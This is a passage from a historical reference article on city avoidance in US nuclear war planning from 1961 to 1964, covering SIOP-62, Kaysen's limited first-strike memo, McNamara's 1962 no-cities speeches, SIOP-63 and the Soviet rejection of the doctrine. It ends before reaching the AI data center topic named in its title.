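# Sparing cities in nuclear war plans, from 1962 to the siting of AI data centers

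## What sparing cities means, and the war plan that could not do it (to 1961)

Sparing cities in nuclear war, also called city avoidance, is the idea that a country at war should aim its nuclear weapons at the enemy's armed forces and avoid hitting its cities, in the hope that the enemy will do the same. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, proposed it publicly in 1962. The Soviet Union rejected it and the US government soon stopped promoting it, but versions of it returned from the 1970s on. In 2025 it was cited as a precedent for building large AI data centers in remote places. The idea is older than McNamara's proposal, but when he took office in January 1961, the United States was about to adopt a war plan that made sparing cities almost impossible.

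Strategists sort nuclear targets into two kinds. Counterforce targeting aims at the opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear forces. Countervalue targeting aims at what a society values, chiefly its cities and industry. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), countervalue was easier and cheaper, and could be done with simpler weapons.

Both words describe the aim of an attack, regardless of who dies in it. Collateral damage is the harm an attack does to civilians and their property without aiming at them, and with nuclear weapons it can include millions of deaths. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent uses them. Every first strike is therefore a counterforce attack, but a counterforce attack can also be retaliation, aimed at weapons the enemy has not yet fired. A reserve force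 consists of weapons that a country keeps back after its initial strikes to threaten the opponent's surviving cities.

### An air base beside a town

People have used "city avoidance" to mean at least three different things. The example of a bomber base with a town outside its gate shows how they differ.

An attacker may aim at a runway rather than the nearby town. This may not protect the townspeople, since a large bomb on the runway would wreck the town too. It also does not require the attacker to hold back any weapons or offer the enemy anything.

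Or the attacker may leave both base and town alone for now, assign a few bombers to the town, and warn the enemy that they will bomb it if the enemy hits one of the attacker's own cities. The town is then a hostage. It is still a target, and the threat works only as long as the town has not been destroyed.

The last possibility is for the country that owns the base to build it on empty steppe, a hundred miles from anyone. A strike on the runway then kills mostly the people who work there. But the town is no safer from an enemy who wants to destroy its factories and may have no interest in restraint or bargaining.

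So each can be present without the others, and different people control them. The attacker picks the aim points and the reserves, while the country under threat picks where to put its bases, usually years before any war. Holding hostages also requires an enemy who notices that the town is still standing, understands why, and has enough command over its own forces to respond in kind. That last requirement caused most of the trouble in the following decades.

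### From the Air Force to RAND

Through the 1950s the American armed services argued about targets, and each favored a theory that suited its own weapons. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force Chief of Staff, said in a February 1954 speech that the United States could now win by disarming an enemy, without having to wipe out his population, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Navy held in 1959 that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centers was enough to deter, and that 45 submarines with Polaris missiles would come close to providing that ability.

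In its counterforce planning, the Air Force was not yet offering to spare anything. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, made the enemy's atomic forces its first priority. Its third was the enemy's "war sustaining resources", and much of a country's war industry is in its cities.

The offer came out of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked closely with the Air Force. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare credits the original no-cities concept to Bernard Brodie, a RAND strategist, and its elaboration to William Kaufmann, his former student. The attribution should be treated with some caution, because the same account misidentifies Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, as National Security Adviser, a job that McGeorge Bundy held. Brodie (1965), in *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy*, traced McNamara's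 ideas to a small, tight circle of former RAND people around Albert Wohlstetter, with Kaufmann as a dedicated member. But he was writing mainly about McNamara's enthusiasm for conventional forces, so the review does not establish who first thought of sparing cities. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, by Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), two members of that circle, addressed whether to target cities or military forces as part of an attack on the theory that a minimum force was enough to deter.

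According to the Weapons and Warfare account, Kaufmann's version had two parts. The United States would answer an attack by striking known Soviet military targets instead of population centers, and it would strike in steps of rising intensity so that the Soviet leadership had a chance to stop before the next one. Kaufmann had given the briefing to the Air Force dozens of times with little effect. On 10 February 1961 he gave it to McNamara, who took in the four-hour presentation within an hour. A week earlier, SAC officers had shown McNamara the existing war plan, and he had objected that it would hit some targets four to ten times over.

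McNamara ordered the policy revised. Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, wrote a draft that ruled out indiscriminate attacks on population centers but called for holding back ready forces that could still threaten them. In the air base example, Ellsberg wanted the attacker to aim at the runways and keep the towns as hostages. McNamara sent the draft to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in May.

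Air & Space Forces Magazine dates McNamara's adoption of counterforce to that February. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, an introduction to the official documents on the period, describes the change as taking shape only by the fall of 1961. The later date seems more accurate for any change beyond McNamara's own opinion, because in September the Joint Chiefs were still explaining a very different plan to the President.

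### SIOP-62

That plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Until 1960, several commands each planned their own atomic strikes, often on the same places. The SIOP put nearly all of these strikes into one schedule. The Joint Chiefs briefed President Kennedy on it on 13 September 1961, and the text of the briefing survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

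The war plan's target list originated in an official study, No. 2009, which had compared three ways of retaliating: against military targets, against cities and industry, and against an "optimum mix" of the two. The study found shortcomings in attacking either kind alone and no major ones in the mix. President Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960. Planners then cut a catalogue of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations, and found that 1,060 aim points would cover all of these, because one weapon could often destroy several neighboring targets. Co-location, the presence of military targets in or near populated areas, let planners use fewer weapons, but it also meant that a strike on an air base would destroy the town beside it.

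Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, had set out the expected results a week before the briefing, in a memorandum of 5 September to Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor (*Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen 1961). He distinguished the alert force, which could leave almost at once, from the full force, which needed more than a day to get ready.

| SIOP-62, figures from Kaysen | Alert force | Full force |
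|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 874 | 2,258 |
| Weapons | 1,447 | 3,423 |
| Aim points | 480 | 1,077 |
| Soviet urban-industrial complexes destroyed | 199 | 295 |
| Casualties, share of all Soviet people | 37% | 54% |
| Casualties, share of Soviet city dwellers | 55% | 71% |
| Casualties, share of all Chinese people | 10% | 16% |

The Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy slightly different totals for the full force, 2,244 delivery systems and 3,267 weapons, but the difference is too small to matter. The meaning of "casualties" is less certain, because the word can include the injured. Kaysen wrote that the strikes would "kill" these shares of the population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives estimates of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead. Since 108 million was about half the Soviet population, most of the casualties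 were probably deaths. Kaysen thought the official numbers were too low because they covered only the first 72 hours.

China would suffer this even if it had stayed out of the war. Burr (2001) points out in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that SIOP-62 called for attacks on China and Eastern Europe along with the Soviet Union, whatever started the war.

The plan's fourteen options, as listed in the briefing, depended on how many hours the forces had had to prepare, and none offered a different kind of war. The plan also had one real withhold, a set of targets that commanders could leave unstruck while carrying out the rest of the plan. They could spare the Soviet satellite countries, except for their air defenses. The Joint Chiefs added that the President's control over the forces would let him order no direct attacks on cities, but they explained why he should not do so.

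Some of their reasons were practical. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and later waves of bombers relied on the damage that earlier waves would have done. Nobody could rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out, and most of the weapons held back might not survive to be used later.

They also told Kennedy that about 800 of the plan's roughly 1,000 aim points were already military. With so many military targets, so many of them close to cities, and so much fallout, they doubted that the Soviets could tell an attack on military targets from an attack on everything, even if Washington told them which it was. Leaving out the cities would still produce casualties of "many millions". By its aim points, SIOP-62 was about four-fifths counterforce, yet it would have killed around half the Soviet population, so a count of aim points is a poor guide to who would die.

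Kaysen attributed the plan's rigidity to military planners' beliefs. They expected the Soviets to attack cities whatever the United States did, so they saw no point in being selective. They measured victory by who came out relatively ahead. By that measure, the United States would win if it lost 30% of its people and the Communist bloc lost 60%, and every weapon moved from factories to airfields would reduce the margin. They also worried, more quietly, that a surprise attack might leave American forces and headquarters unable to choose among options, and that the Soviets would hear of the options and be tempted to attack.

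Kaysen was bothered most that nobody had seriously considered whether American targeting might influence Soviet targeting. The whole case for sparing cities depends on that influence. The Joint Chiefs argued that the Soviets would not be able to see the restraint, which was a good objection when the attack had 800 aim points.

### Kaysen's small first strike

Kaysen wrote during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given the West until December to settle the status of West Berlin, and the wall had gone up in August. American contingency plans called for increasingly large ground attacks to reopen access to the city. If those failed, the next step was SIOP-62. Kaysen asked whether killing more than half the Soviet population was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions at the East German border.

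He proposed a much smaller attack, which the United States would launch first. Its targets were the forces that could reach America: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases the bombers would have to pass through, and 16 aim points at missile sites, 88 in all. He ruled out American missiles, which were few, unreliable and of uncertain accuracy. That left bombers, but by the usual calculations the attack would need so many that Soviet radar would see them coming.

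To reduce the number, he assumed that the staging bases could wait for a second wave. The censors cut this assumption from the memorandum, but Burr found it in a staff summary. That left 62 aim points for the first wave. About a third of them, 21, lay close enough to another that one bomber could hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. He raised the number to 55 to allow for losing a quarter on the way. The bombers would fan out, cross the border at low altitude, and drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes.

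Kaysen estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000. The Joint Chiefs had said that an attack on military targets alone would still cause many millions of casualties. The two estimates do not really conflict, because the Joint Chiefs assumed some 800 aim points and Kaysen assumed 88, with bombs that would explode in the air and so produce far less fallout than bursts on the ground. He also wrote that his estimate held "given the locations of the targets". It therefore depended on Soviet bomber bases not being too close to Soviet towns, which American planners could not control. In the text since declassified, neither he nor the Joint Chiefs discussed moving American bases away from American towns.

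The rest of Kaysen's scheme was about bargaining. SIOP-62 had no reserve force beyond the aircraft that returned from their missions. Kaysen wanted to hold back a considerable part of the American force and tell Khrushchev that the United States would keep to military targets unless he hit American cities, and that most of its weapons would stay out of the war if he accepted American terms. Soviet cities would "stand as hostages" to the next wave. Kaysen's draft order for the planning study also asked for as little damage as possible to Soviet "governmental authority." This fits the scheme, since a Soviet government had to survive to accept the terms.

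He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than anyone knew of, that the bombers might have dispersed or be in the air, and that submarines might be at sea. He called his own allowance for losses "quite arbitrary". If a few large weapons got through to cities such as New York and Chicago, between 5 and 13 million Americans would die. The shorter-range missiles that threatened Western Europe were another 25 aim points, which he left either to follow-on strikes or to the hope that the threat to Soviet cities would restrain Khrushchev in Europe too. He admitted that whether the incentives would work at all was "a matter of speculation". His best argument was that if a president was going to start a nuclear war over Berlin, the alternative to this plan was SIOP-62.

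This early plan was therefore a first-strike plan, and it could spare cities only because it struck first. Kaysen expected bombers to carry more than three-quarters of the explosive power the Soviets could send, and 41 American aircraft could deal with those bombers only by catching them on the ground, on known bases, without warning. The reserve force also depended on striking first. The Joint Chiefs feared that weapons held back would not survive a Soviet attack, and they had only 80 Polaris missiles in submarines that might. Kaysen's reserve would be fairly safe because the Soviets would not have attacked yet. SIOP-62 could also be launched pre-emptively, but Burr notes that this option was for strategic warning of an imminent Soviet attack. Kaysen's strike would follow a defeat on the ground, whether or not a Soviet nuclear attack seemed imminent. Soviet critics would soon say that counterforce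 had always meant striking first.

Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the idea on 19 September. The same day, he sent General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a list of questions that Burr takes to reflect the President's own concerns. Taylor asked whether the United States could leave urban areas, or China, or Eastern Europe out of an attack, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. Others disliked the idea. According to Weapons and Warfare, Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked what would happen if some of the Soviet weapons survived and were aimed at Washington or New York.

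Lemnitzer answered on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence". He conceded that flexibility was desirable, but said too few American weapons could survive an attack for commanders to hold them back and wait. He did not object to striking first. He promised important elements of flexibility in the next edition, SIOP-63, due in the summer of 1962. Until then, Kennedy had no alternative to the massive attack.

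## McNamara's proposal of 1962 and the reasoning behind it

SIOP-63, the next edition of the American war plan, took effect on 1 August 1962. In the six months before that, McNamara described the thinking behind it to American lawyers, then in secret to the NATO allies, and finally to the public.

McNamara spoke to the American Bar Association in Chicago on 17 February. An extract appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of his statements compiled for their chairman. McNamara said the United States might answer an attack with one massive blow, knock out the enemy's bases before a second salvo, or use its forces "as a bargaining weapon" by threatening further attack. He said well-protected headquarters and communications would let a president choose among these when the time came, so the country did not have to commit in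 advance to any doctrine or set of targets. By May he was ready to say which option he preferred.

### Athens and Ann Arbor

NATO's foreign and defense ministers met in Athens from 4 to 6 May 1962, and McNamara gave his statement on 5 May. The statement was classified COSMIC Top Secret, NATO's highest level, according to a list of archive papers that Gilan (2013) reposted in *su la testa europe nuclear weapons usa*.

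McNamara told the ministers that the alliance should approach a nuclear war, as far as feasible, as states had approached earlier wars. The alliance's main objective should be to destroy the enemy's military forces while trying to preserve allied society. He added that American studies had found "serious limitations" in attacking only cities and in attacking a mixture of civil and military targets. SIOP-62, the American war plan still in force, was based on that mixture, so he was in effect telling the allies that he had little faith in the plan.

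McNamara supported his proposal with estimates for a hypothetical war in 1966. If the Soviets attacked only military targets, about 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans would die. If they also attacked cities and industry, about 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans would die. Europe therefore had even more to gain from Soviet restraint than the United States did. But the lower estimates depended on the Soviets choosing to spare cities and industry, and still meant well over 25 million allied deaths.

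The ministers left all this out of their public communiqué, which NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) reprints. They announced that the United States would keep providing nuclear weapons for the alliance's defense and that members would exchange more information about the role of those weapons.

McNamara made the proposal public a few weeks later, in a commencement address at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Online reprints give different dates for the speech. *McNamara's “No Cities” Speech* (2011) has 9 June, and *“No Cities” Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara* (1962) has 9 July. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dated it 16 June in their digest, and that is the date to use because the digest is an official document from only four years later. The July date probably comes from the issue of the *Department of State Bulletin* that printed the speech.

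Much of the wording came from the Athens speech. The text, which circulates as *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), again gives the principal objective as "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". McNamara said that even after a massive surprise attack, the alliance was strong enough to keep a reserve that could destroy an enemy society "if driven to it". He argued that this gave an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities."

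McNamara later softened one sentence from his speech at the NATO meeting. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), a classified account of how SIOP-63 came about, quotes him as saying there that "our nuclear superiority" and a strategy of controlled response gave hope of minimizing damage. In Ann Arbor, he changed "superiority" to "strength" and "hope" to "some hope".

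McNamara was describing a nuclear war that followed "a major attack on the Alliance", and he did not say that the attack had to be nuclear. The introduction to the 2011 reprint narrows this to a Soviet nuclear attack. But McNamara's words also covered a war in which Soviet divisions overran West Berlin or West Germany and the United States used nuclear weapons first, the situation Kaysen had planned for in 1961.

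McNamara spent only a small part of the speech on sparing cities and much more on urging the Europeans to build up their conventional forces and give up the idea of independent nuclear ones. The two subjects were connected, because small national forces could do little against military targets and would have to aim at cities. If one ally bombed Moscow while the United States was trying to spare it, the Soviets would have little reason to spare New York. McNamara therefore insisted that the target system in a general nuclear war was "indivisible" and that one central authority should control both the attack and the reserve. This part of the speech angered allies, and he soon stopped promoting the whole idea.

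### Why the enemy might hold back

GBH's *Interview with William Kaufmann, 1986* (1986) credits the doctrine to Kaufmann. He started from the premise that the United States, despite having far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, could not count on destroying every Soviet weapon before launch. In GBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a 1986 interview for a television history of the nuclear age, McNamara said that some officers in Strategic Air Command had wanted a plan to disarm the Soviets in one blow, and that such a plan existed. He and Kennedy found it unacceptable because even a few surviving weapons, if they hit American cities, would kill more people than any responsible leader could tolerate. American cities would therefore survive only if the Soviets chose to spare them, and the doctrine was meant to give the Soviets a reason to do so.

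The proposal first required that American weapons could hit Soviet forces without wrecking Soviet cities, and that the Soviets could see the difference during the attack. The Joint Chiefs had doubted this in 1961 and were no more convinced five years later. They wrote in the 1966 digest that it was not clear how the Soviets could destroy American bases without seriously damaging American cities, or how the United States would tell an attack on its forces from an attack on its cities. They had found no explanation in McNamara's statements.

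The United States also needed a reserve force that would survive. If the Soviets could destroy the weapons held back, Washington would lose its threat by waiting. This requirement influenced what McNamara chose to buy. In 1962 he argued that bombers were a poor reserve because they relied on warning and a quick take-off to escape attack, and so had to be committed "very early in the war". A wing of B-52 bombers cost about $1.4 billion to buy and run for five years, which would also pay for 250 Minuteman missiles in hardened, scattered silos or six Polaris submarines. In Ann Arbor he singled out Polaris as especially well suited to serve as the reserve.

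For McNamara's proposal to work, the Soviets had to have cities left to lose and a government still able to order its forces to hold fire.

The hardest requirement was that Soviet commanders be able to wait before firing. In the GBH interview, McNamara addressed this with an anecdote about the journalist Stewart Alsop, who came to tell him that the Soviets were hardening their missile sites. McNamara replied that if so, "thank God." Alsop printed the remark, and a senator demanded McNamara's resignation, perhaps jokingly. McNamara reasoned that a government with vulnerable missiles has to fire them or lose them. If the Soviets had weapons that would survive an attack, they would be less likely to fire the first ones at cities. They might aim at American military targets and keep a reserve in case the war escalated.

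The bargain to spare cities works best when both sides have secure reserves. This fits badly with an attack aimed mainly at destroying the enemy's nuclear forces. The more such an attack succeeds, the fewer weapons the enemy has left to hold back, and the more it will rush to use them.

### Cities as hostages

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and had worked at RAND, gave the idea its best-known theoretical treatment in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that an intact city is worth more to an attacker than a ruined one, because the attacker can hold it hostage and the enemy will give something up to keep it unharmed. Military planners had mostly thought of cities as targets to destroy early, to weaken the enemy's war effort or to punish him. Schelling reasoned that if the attacker can destroy a city just as well two days later, and its factories make no difference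 to the fighting in the meantime, destroying it at once gains him almost nothing and deprives him of his main means of influence.

On this view, a nuclear war would still involve bargaining. Attacks on military forces would reduce what the enemy could do, while the threat to his cities would influence how he chose to use his remaining weapons. Each side would try to influence the other through what it hit, what it visibly spared, and what it said it would hit next. Ending the war through bargaining would also require each side to be able to communicate and to offer terms that the other preferred to more destruction.

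Schelling saw the difficulty that McNamara's reply to Alsop had touched on. A large campaign against military forces would be violent and confusing for the people under it. It might break up the enemy's command, and it would press the enemy to use weapons he was about to lose. But a side that holds cities hostage wants its enemy calm and in control of himself. I think this is the deepest problem with combining the two halves of McNamara's proposal in one war plan, however many weapons either side owns.

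### When sparing cities pays

The incentive can be written as a short inequality, which is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers. Neither McNamara nor Schelling put it this way. Suppose a government in a nuclear war is deciding whether to strike the enemy's cities. V is the value of its own surviving cities, and M is what it gains by striking, for example by destroying arms factories. The chance of losing its own cities is p if it spares the enemy's cities and q if it strikes them.

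If the government spares the enemy's cities, its expected loss is p × V. If it strikes them, its expected loss is q × V, less the gain M. Sparing is the better choice when p × V is smaller than q × V − M, which rearranges to:

(q − p) × V > M

Suppose V is 100, q is 0.9, p is 0.1 and M is 20. The left side is 0.8 × 100 = 80, well above 20, so sparing is better. If p is instead 0.8, because the enemy will probably hit the cities anyway, the left side falls to 10 and striking is better. With the other numbers unchanged, the two choices are equal when p is 0.7.

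The value of the cities hardly matters if restraint does not protect them. When p equals q, the left side is zero however large V is, so any gain justifies striking. Kaysen had found American military planners close to this view in 1961, and the way they measured victory also made M large.

A low q also makes a government's promise to spare cities harder to believe. Suppose a successful attack on the enemy's forces has left him few weapons, so that q is only 0.25 while p is still 0.1. The left side is then 15, which is less than 20. A government facing a nearly disarmed enemy has less to fear from striking his cities. The American reserve had to be secure for the same reason, because the Soviets would have little reason for restraint if they thought they could destroy it.

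Both governments have to pass this test, and each one's p depends on what it expects the other to decide. If each expects restraint, p is low on both sides and restraint makes sense, but if each expects attack, p is high and both attack. McNamara's speech can be read as an attempt to shift those expectations before a war. The inequality leaves out a good deal, notably that a country can lose its cities one at a time, which makes Schelling's bargaining possible.

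### What SIOP-63 could spare

The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, an inter-service group at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha, had to turn these ideas into flight plans. Its director, General Thomas Power, saw no need for new instructions and was prepared to reuse the old ones. The Joint Chiefs were uneasy about the whole approach and warned, in a paper on national policy summarized by the State Department, that too much inhibition could damage "the offensive spirit". According to Strategic Air Command, when McNamara's office asked in 1961 for options that would avoid cities, the senior commanders replied that the forces could not yet carry them out.

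The new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October 1961 all the same. It divided the targets into three tasks:

- Task I covered the nuclear delivery forces of the Soviet Union, China and their allies, such as bomber bases and missile sites. Planners were to make every effort to limit damage to people and industry, and to leave out national military headquarters.
- Task II added other military forces and resources outside major urban areas, including tactical air bases, military headquarters and transport.
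- Task III consisted of deliberate attacks on military targets inside urban areas and on selected industry, technology and government control centers.

A president could combine the tasks in five ways. "Tactical warning" in the table means warning that an enemy attack is already under way.

| Option | Circumstances | Tasks carried out | Forces held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US pre-emption | I | Those for II and III |
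| II | US pre-emption | I and II | Those for III |
| III | Tactical warning | I | Those for II and III |
| IV | Tactical warning | I and II | Those for III |
| V | Tactical warning | I, II and III | None |

These five options were different kinds of attack, unlike the options in SIOP-62, and four of them excluded deliberate strikes on cities. Under any of them, the president could also withhold attacks on China or any of the Soviet satellite states. The guidance moved military targets in urban areas into Task III, which meant that sparing cities would leave some useful targets untouched.

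The cities remained hostages because planners had to keep enough weapons for Task III to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The guidance used floor space to set the size of the force, not as an objective, but the threat behind Options I to IV was of roughly that scale.

The Joint Chiefs approved the plan on 19 June, three days after McNamara's speech in Ann Arbor, and it included much of what he had described there. In practice, though, it was least able to spare cities in a war that began with a Soviet surprise attack, the case he had talked about most confidently.

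Planners gave the lowest priority to Option III, a strike on nuclear forces alone after a Soviet attack had begun, because they thought its use unlikely. General Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone would ever order it. The guidance required planners to favor Option V, which included the cities, if programming forces for a withhold conflicted with another part of the plan.

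The reserve was even weaker. McNamara had called Polaris a natural reserve force, but Strategic Air Command recorded that SIOP-63 could not use missiles that way, because there were too few of them and the plan needed them early against Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1962 the plan had 247 ballistic missiles and 1,712 aircraft. Its "limited capability" for a protected reserve came mainly from bombers, which McNamara had said could not be kept in reserve. These bombers were on alert and assigned to urban targets, and they could be held back if the United States struck first and the strike went well. The arrangement resembled Kaysen's scheme of 1961.

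Leaving a city off the target list also did not keep it safe. The guidance called for a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases and known missile sites, and it does not appear to have exempted bases near towns. Planners lowered weapon yields and raised burst heights to reduce fallout on friendly, neutral and satellite countries, but in May 1962 the calculated radiation at some monitoring points was still above the Joint Chiefs' limits. Those calculations did not include fallout from Soviet weapons.

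To choose among options during a war, a president also needed communications that could survive an attack, and the existing ones probably could not. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the planning staff's deputy director until January 1962, doubted that they would work and preferred to trust commanders in the field to do their best. Unreliable communications were a serious weakness in a plan whose purpose was central control. The staff counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action in SIOP-63, but a commander cut off from Washington would not know which of them the president wanted.

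SIOP-63 therefore let the United States withhold deliberate attacks on cities, a change from its predecessor. Even if it did so, there was a poor chance that those cities would stay intact or that the Soviets would recognize the restraint.

### McNamara's account in 1986

McNamara later discussed the proposal in two interviews for the series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. In one he denied intending a shift to counterforce. In the other, GBH's *Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986 [2]* (1986), he said that the main purpose of the Ann Arbor speech had been to move NATO away from massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a small Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear one. Its other two messages were a proposal to limit a nuclear war to military targets and a warning about independent nuclear forces.

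McNamara was no longer sure that the speech had been right even for its time, though on balance he was inclined to think so. If it was, he thought it was right only for "a very narrow window in the nuclear age", when the United States had about twenty times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. By 1986 he thought that limiting a nuclear war was "absolutely impossible", given the size of both forces and the detailed plans for using them.

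McNamara recalled about 6,000 American strategic warheads in one interview and about 5,000 in the other, against some 300 Soviet ones. According to Strategic Air Command, 3,419 weapons were committed to SIOP-63 in August 1962, and 3,711 by December. That count leaves out the forces of NATO's commander in Europe and may not include every weapon in the stockpile, so it does not disprove either of his totals. If his Soviet figure is right, the weapons in the plan outnumbered the Soviet force by about eleven to one, which is a real advantage but smaller than the one he remembered. He also misdated both speeches, putting Athens in April and Ann Arbor in May.

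A more important difference between the interview and the record is the size of the attack. McNamara remembered hoping that a war might begin with "a relatively small number of warheads" fired at military targets and then stop. In Ann Arbor he had called for a campaign against "all of the enemy's vital nuclear capabilities", and Task I of SIOP-63 was meant to carry it out. The small exchange he described in 1986 would have left the Soviets more time to think and more weapons to hold in reserve, so it would probably have been better for sparing cities than his 1962 proposal.

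Nuclear superiority gave the United States enough weapons to attack Soviet forces and still threaten Soviet cities, but it also gave the Soviets a reason to strike first instead of waiting for an offer to spare their cities. McNamara told GBH that a Soviet leader in 1962, with a few hundred unprotected weapons facing thousands of American ones, would have been "scared to death" and tempted to fire first in a crisis.

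## Why the Soviet Union rejected the proposal (1962 to 1964)

On 14 January 1960, more than two years before the Ann Arbor speech, Khrushchev said in a public speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's legislature, that in a nuclear war no capital and no large industrial center would "remain unattacked in the very first minutes". Scott (1971), in *Soviet Military Doctrine*, traces a decade of Soviet doctrine back to this speech. She adds that most American readers knew that several of the speech's claims about the balance of forces were inaccurate.

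Khrushchev replied to McNamara in a speech on 10 July 1962, which the party newspaper *Pravda* printed the next day. *Soviet Strategy at the Crossroads* (Wolfe, 1964), a RAND study of Soviet military writing, reports that Khrushchev and his marshals flatly rejected what they called an attempt to set "rules" for nuclear war. Khrushchev had been making the related argument since 1957 that neither side in a general war would concede defeat while it still had weapons to use, however devastating.

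Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, who had been Chief of the General Staff in 1960, followed on 19 July with an article in the army newspaper *Red Star*, "A Suicidal Strategy". He called McNamara's doctrine "concrete and practical evidence of preparation for a preventive war". A preventive war is one that a government starts at a time of its own choosing, whereas pre-emption means striking first because an enemy attack seems to be on its way. Soviet writers accused the Americans of planning a preventive war and denied that the Soviet Union was planning a pre-emptive strike.

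McNamara answered in an interview with Stewart Alsop that the *Saturday Evening Post* published in December. He said the implications of his strategy were "exactly the opposite", because a country with "a sure second-strike capability" would feel no pressure to fire first.

The fullest Soviet reply came in October 1963, in the second edition of *Military Strategy*, a book by fifteen officers, edited by Sokolovsky. The first edition had appeared too early to address McNamara's doctrine, but the second discussed it for five pages. Goure (1964), in *Notes on the Second Edition of Marshal V. D. Sokolovskii's "Military Strategy"*, compared the two Russian texts line by line for RAND. He warned that the book was not an official handbook, but he thought the second edition carried more authority than the first because officers had discussed the first at the General Staff Academy and elsewhere before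 it was revised.

Wolfe noticed that Soviet writers used "counterforce" and "city-sparing" more or less as synonyms. McNamara had proposed both to attack Soviet forces and to hold Soviet cities hostage so that American cities would survive. Most of the Soviet objections were to the attack on forces, and several of them do not apply to the bargain over cities.

### Bases in towns

Sokolovsky had argued in July 1962 that most military targets lay in or near populated places. The officers repeated this in the book, writing that the majority were in "large or small cities and inhabited centers". If so, it was hard to see how anyone could convince others to follow rules for sparing cities.

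The officers said that to follow the rules and make their strategy believable, the Americans and their European allies would have to start by moving all their military installations out of their large cities. The officers then dismissed the idea as unrealistic. They added that, according to the *New York Times* of 9 July 1963, the Soviet Union would conclude from the start of such a removal that the Americans were preparing to attack.

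This was a clever debating move because it left the Americans no way to show good faith. The argument treated keeping bases in cities as proof that they weren't serious about sparing cities, and moving the bases as proof that they were planning a war. The officers avoided saying themselves that Moscow would see a removal as preparation for war. They instead quoted an American newspaper's guess about Soviet thinking, which is weak evidence of how Soviet intelligence would have judged it.

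The argument has some merit. A country that has moved its bases away from its population would lose fewer people in a war confined to military targets, so a rival could reasonably worry that its leaders might be readier to risk one. But the speed of the move would matter a great deal, and the officers gave no timescale. A new bomber base in an empty region takes years to build, in full view of other countries, so it is weak evidence of an imminent attack. Clearing headquarters and aircraft out of cities within a few days during a crisis would look much more like preparation for war.

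The Soviet complaint that military targets lay close to cities was sound. The Joint Chiefs had made much the same complaint to Kennedy in 1961, and SIOP-63 had only partly addressed it. But it was becoming less true of missiles. The Soviet officers expected the United States to have 1,190 intercontinental missiles by 1966, 950 of them Minutemen, and another 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara had described the Minuteman silos as scattered, and submarines on patrol were away from cities. The problem remained serious for bombers, ports and headquarters, and above all for Western Europe, which Soviet writers described as densely packed with people and industry.

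### Surprise

The officers listed what a counterforce strategy would need:

- a widespread system of shelters, whose value in a future war they called "quite problematic";
- enough reliable reconnaissance;
- large numbers of accurate, reliable and ready missiles, since there were far more military targets than cities;
- dependable command, warning and communications;
- careful joint planning by the whole Western coalition, with extensive use of computers;
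- surprise.

They based their main charge on the last item. They wrote that a strategy of winning by destroying the enemy's armed forces could not rest on the idea of a "retaliatory strike" and needed preventive action.

If the Soviets fired first, many of their missile sites and airfields would be empty by the time American weapons arrived. Attacking those sites would be worthwhile only if the Soviets had held back a good part of their force. McNamara hoped they would, but the Soviet officers' own doctrine called for using nuclear weapons on a massive scale at the very start. If the Soviets followed that doctrine, retaliating against their military forces would save few American cities.

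American records from these years largely support the officers. Kaysen's plan had depended on surprise, and the planners of SIOP-63 thought a purely counterforce reply to a Soviet attack unlikely. McNamara's reply in December 1962 did not really answer the officers' argument. He said that the United States would not need to strike first, which was true if its own weapons could survive. But the Soviets were right that an attack on their forces would work much better if it came first.

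The Soviet claim that Washington was preparing a preventive war was weaker. The Soviets cited Kennedy's statement that the United States might, under some conditions, use nuclear weapons first. But NATO had never ruled out first use, because it might need nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Keeping that option was very different from planning an unprovoked attack.

Khrushchev does not seem to have believed the charge. *Soviet Strategic Doctrine for the Start of War* (Halpern, 1962), a top-secret working paper for the CIA, reports that Khrushchev told an American visitor in 1958 that the United States could not start a war because of its constitution. Wolfe judged that Khrushchev privately thought a deliberate Western attack rather unlikely without extreme provocation. The officers also weakened their own charge by writing that American experts saw less and less chance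 of achieving surprise, because radar and other sensors could detect a missile launch in time for the victim to respond.

### Weapons that no one could find

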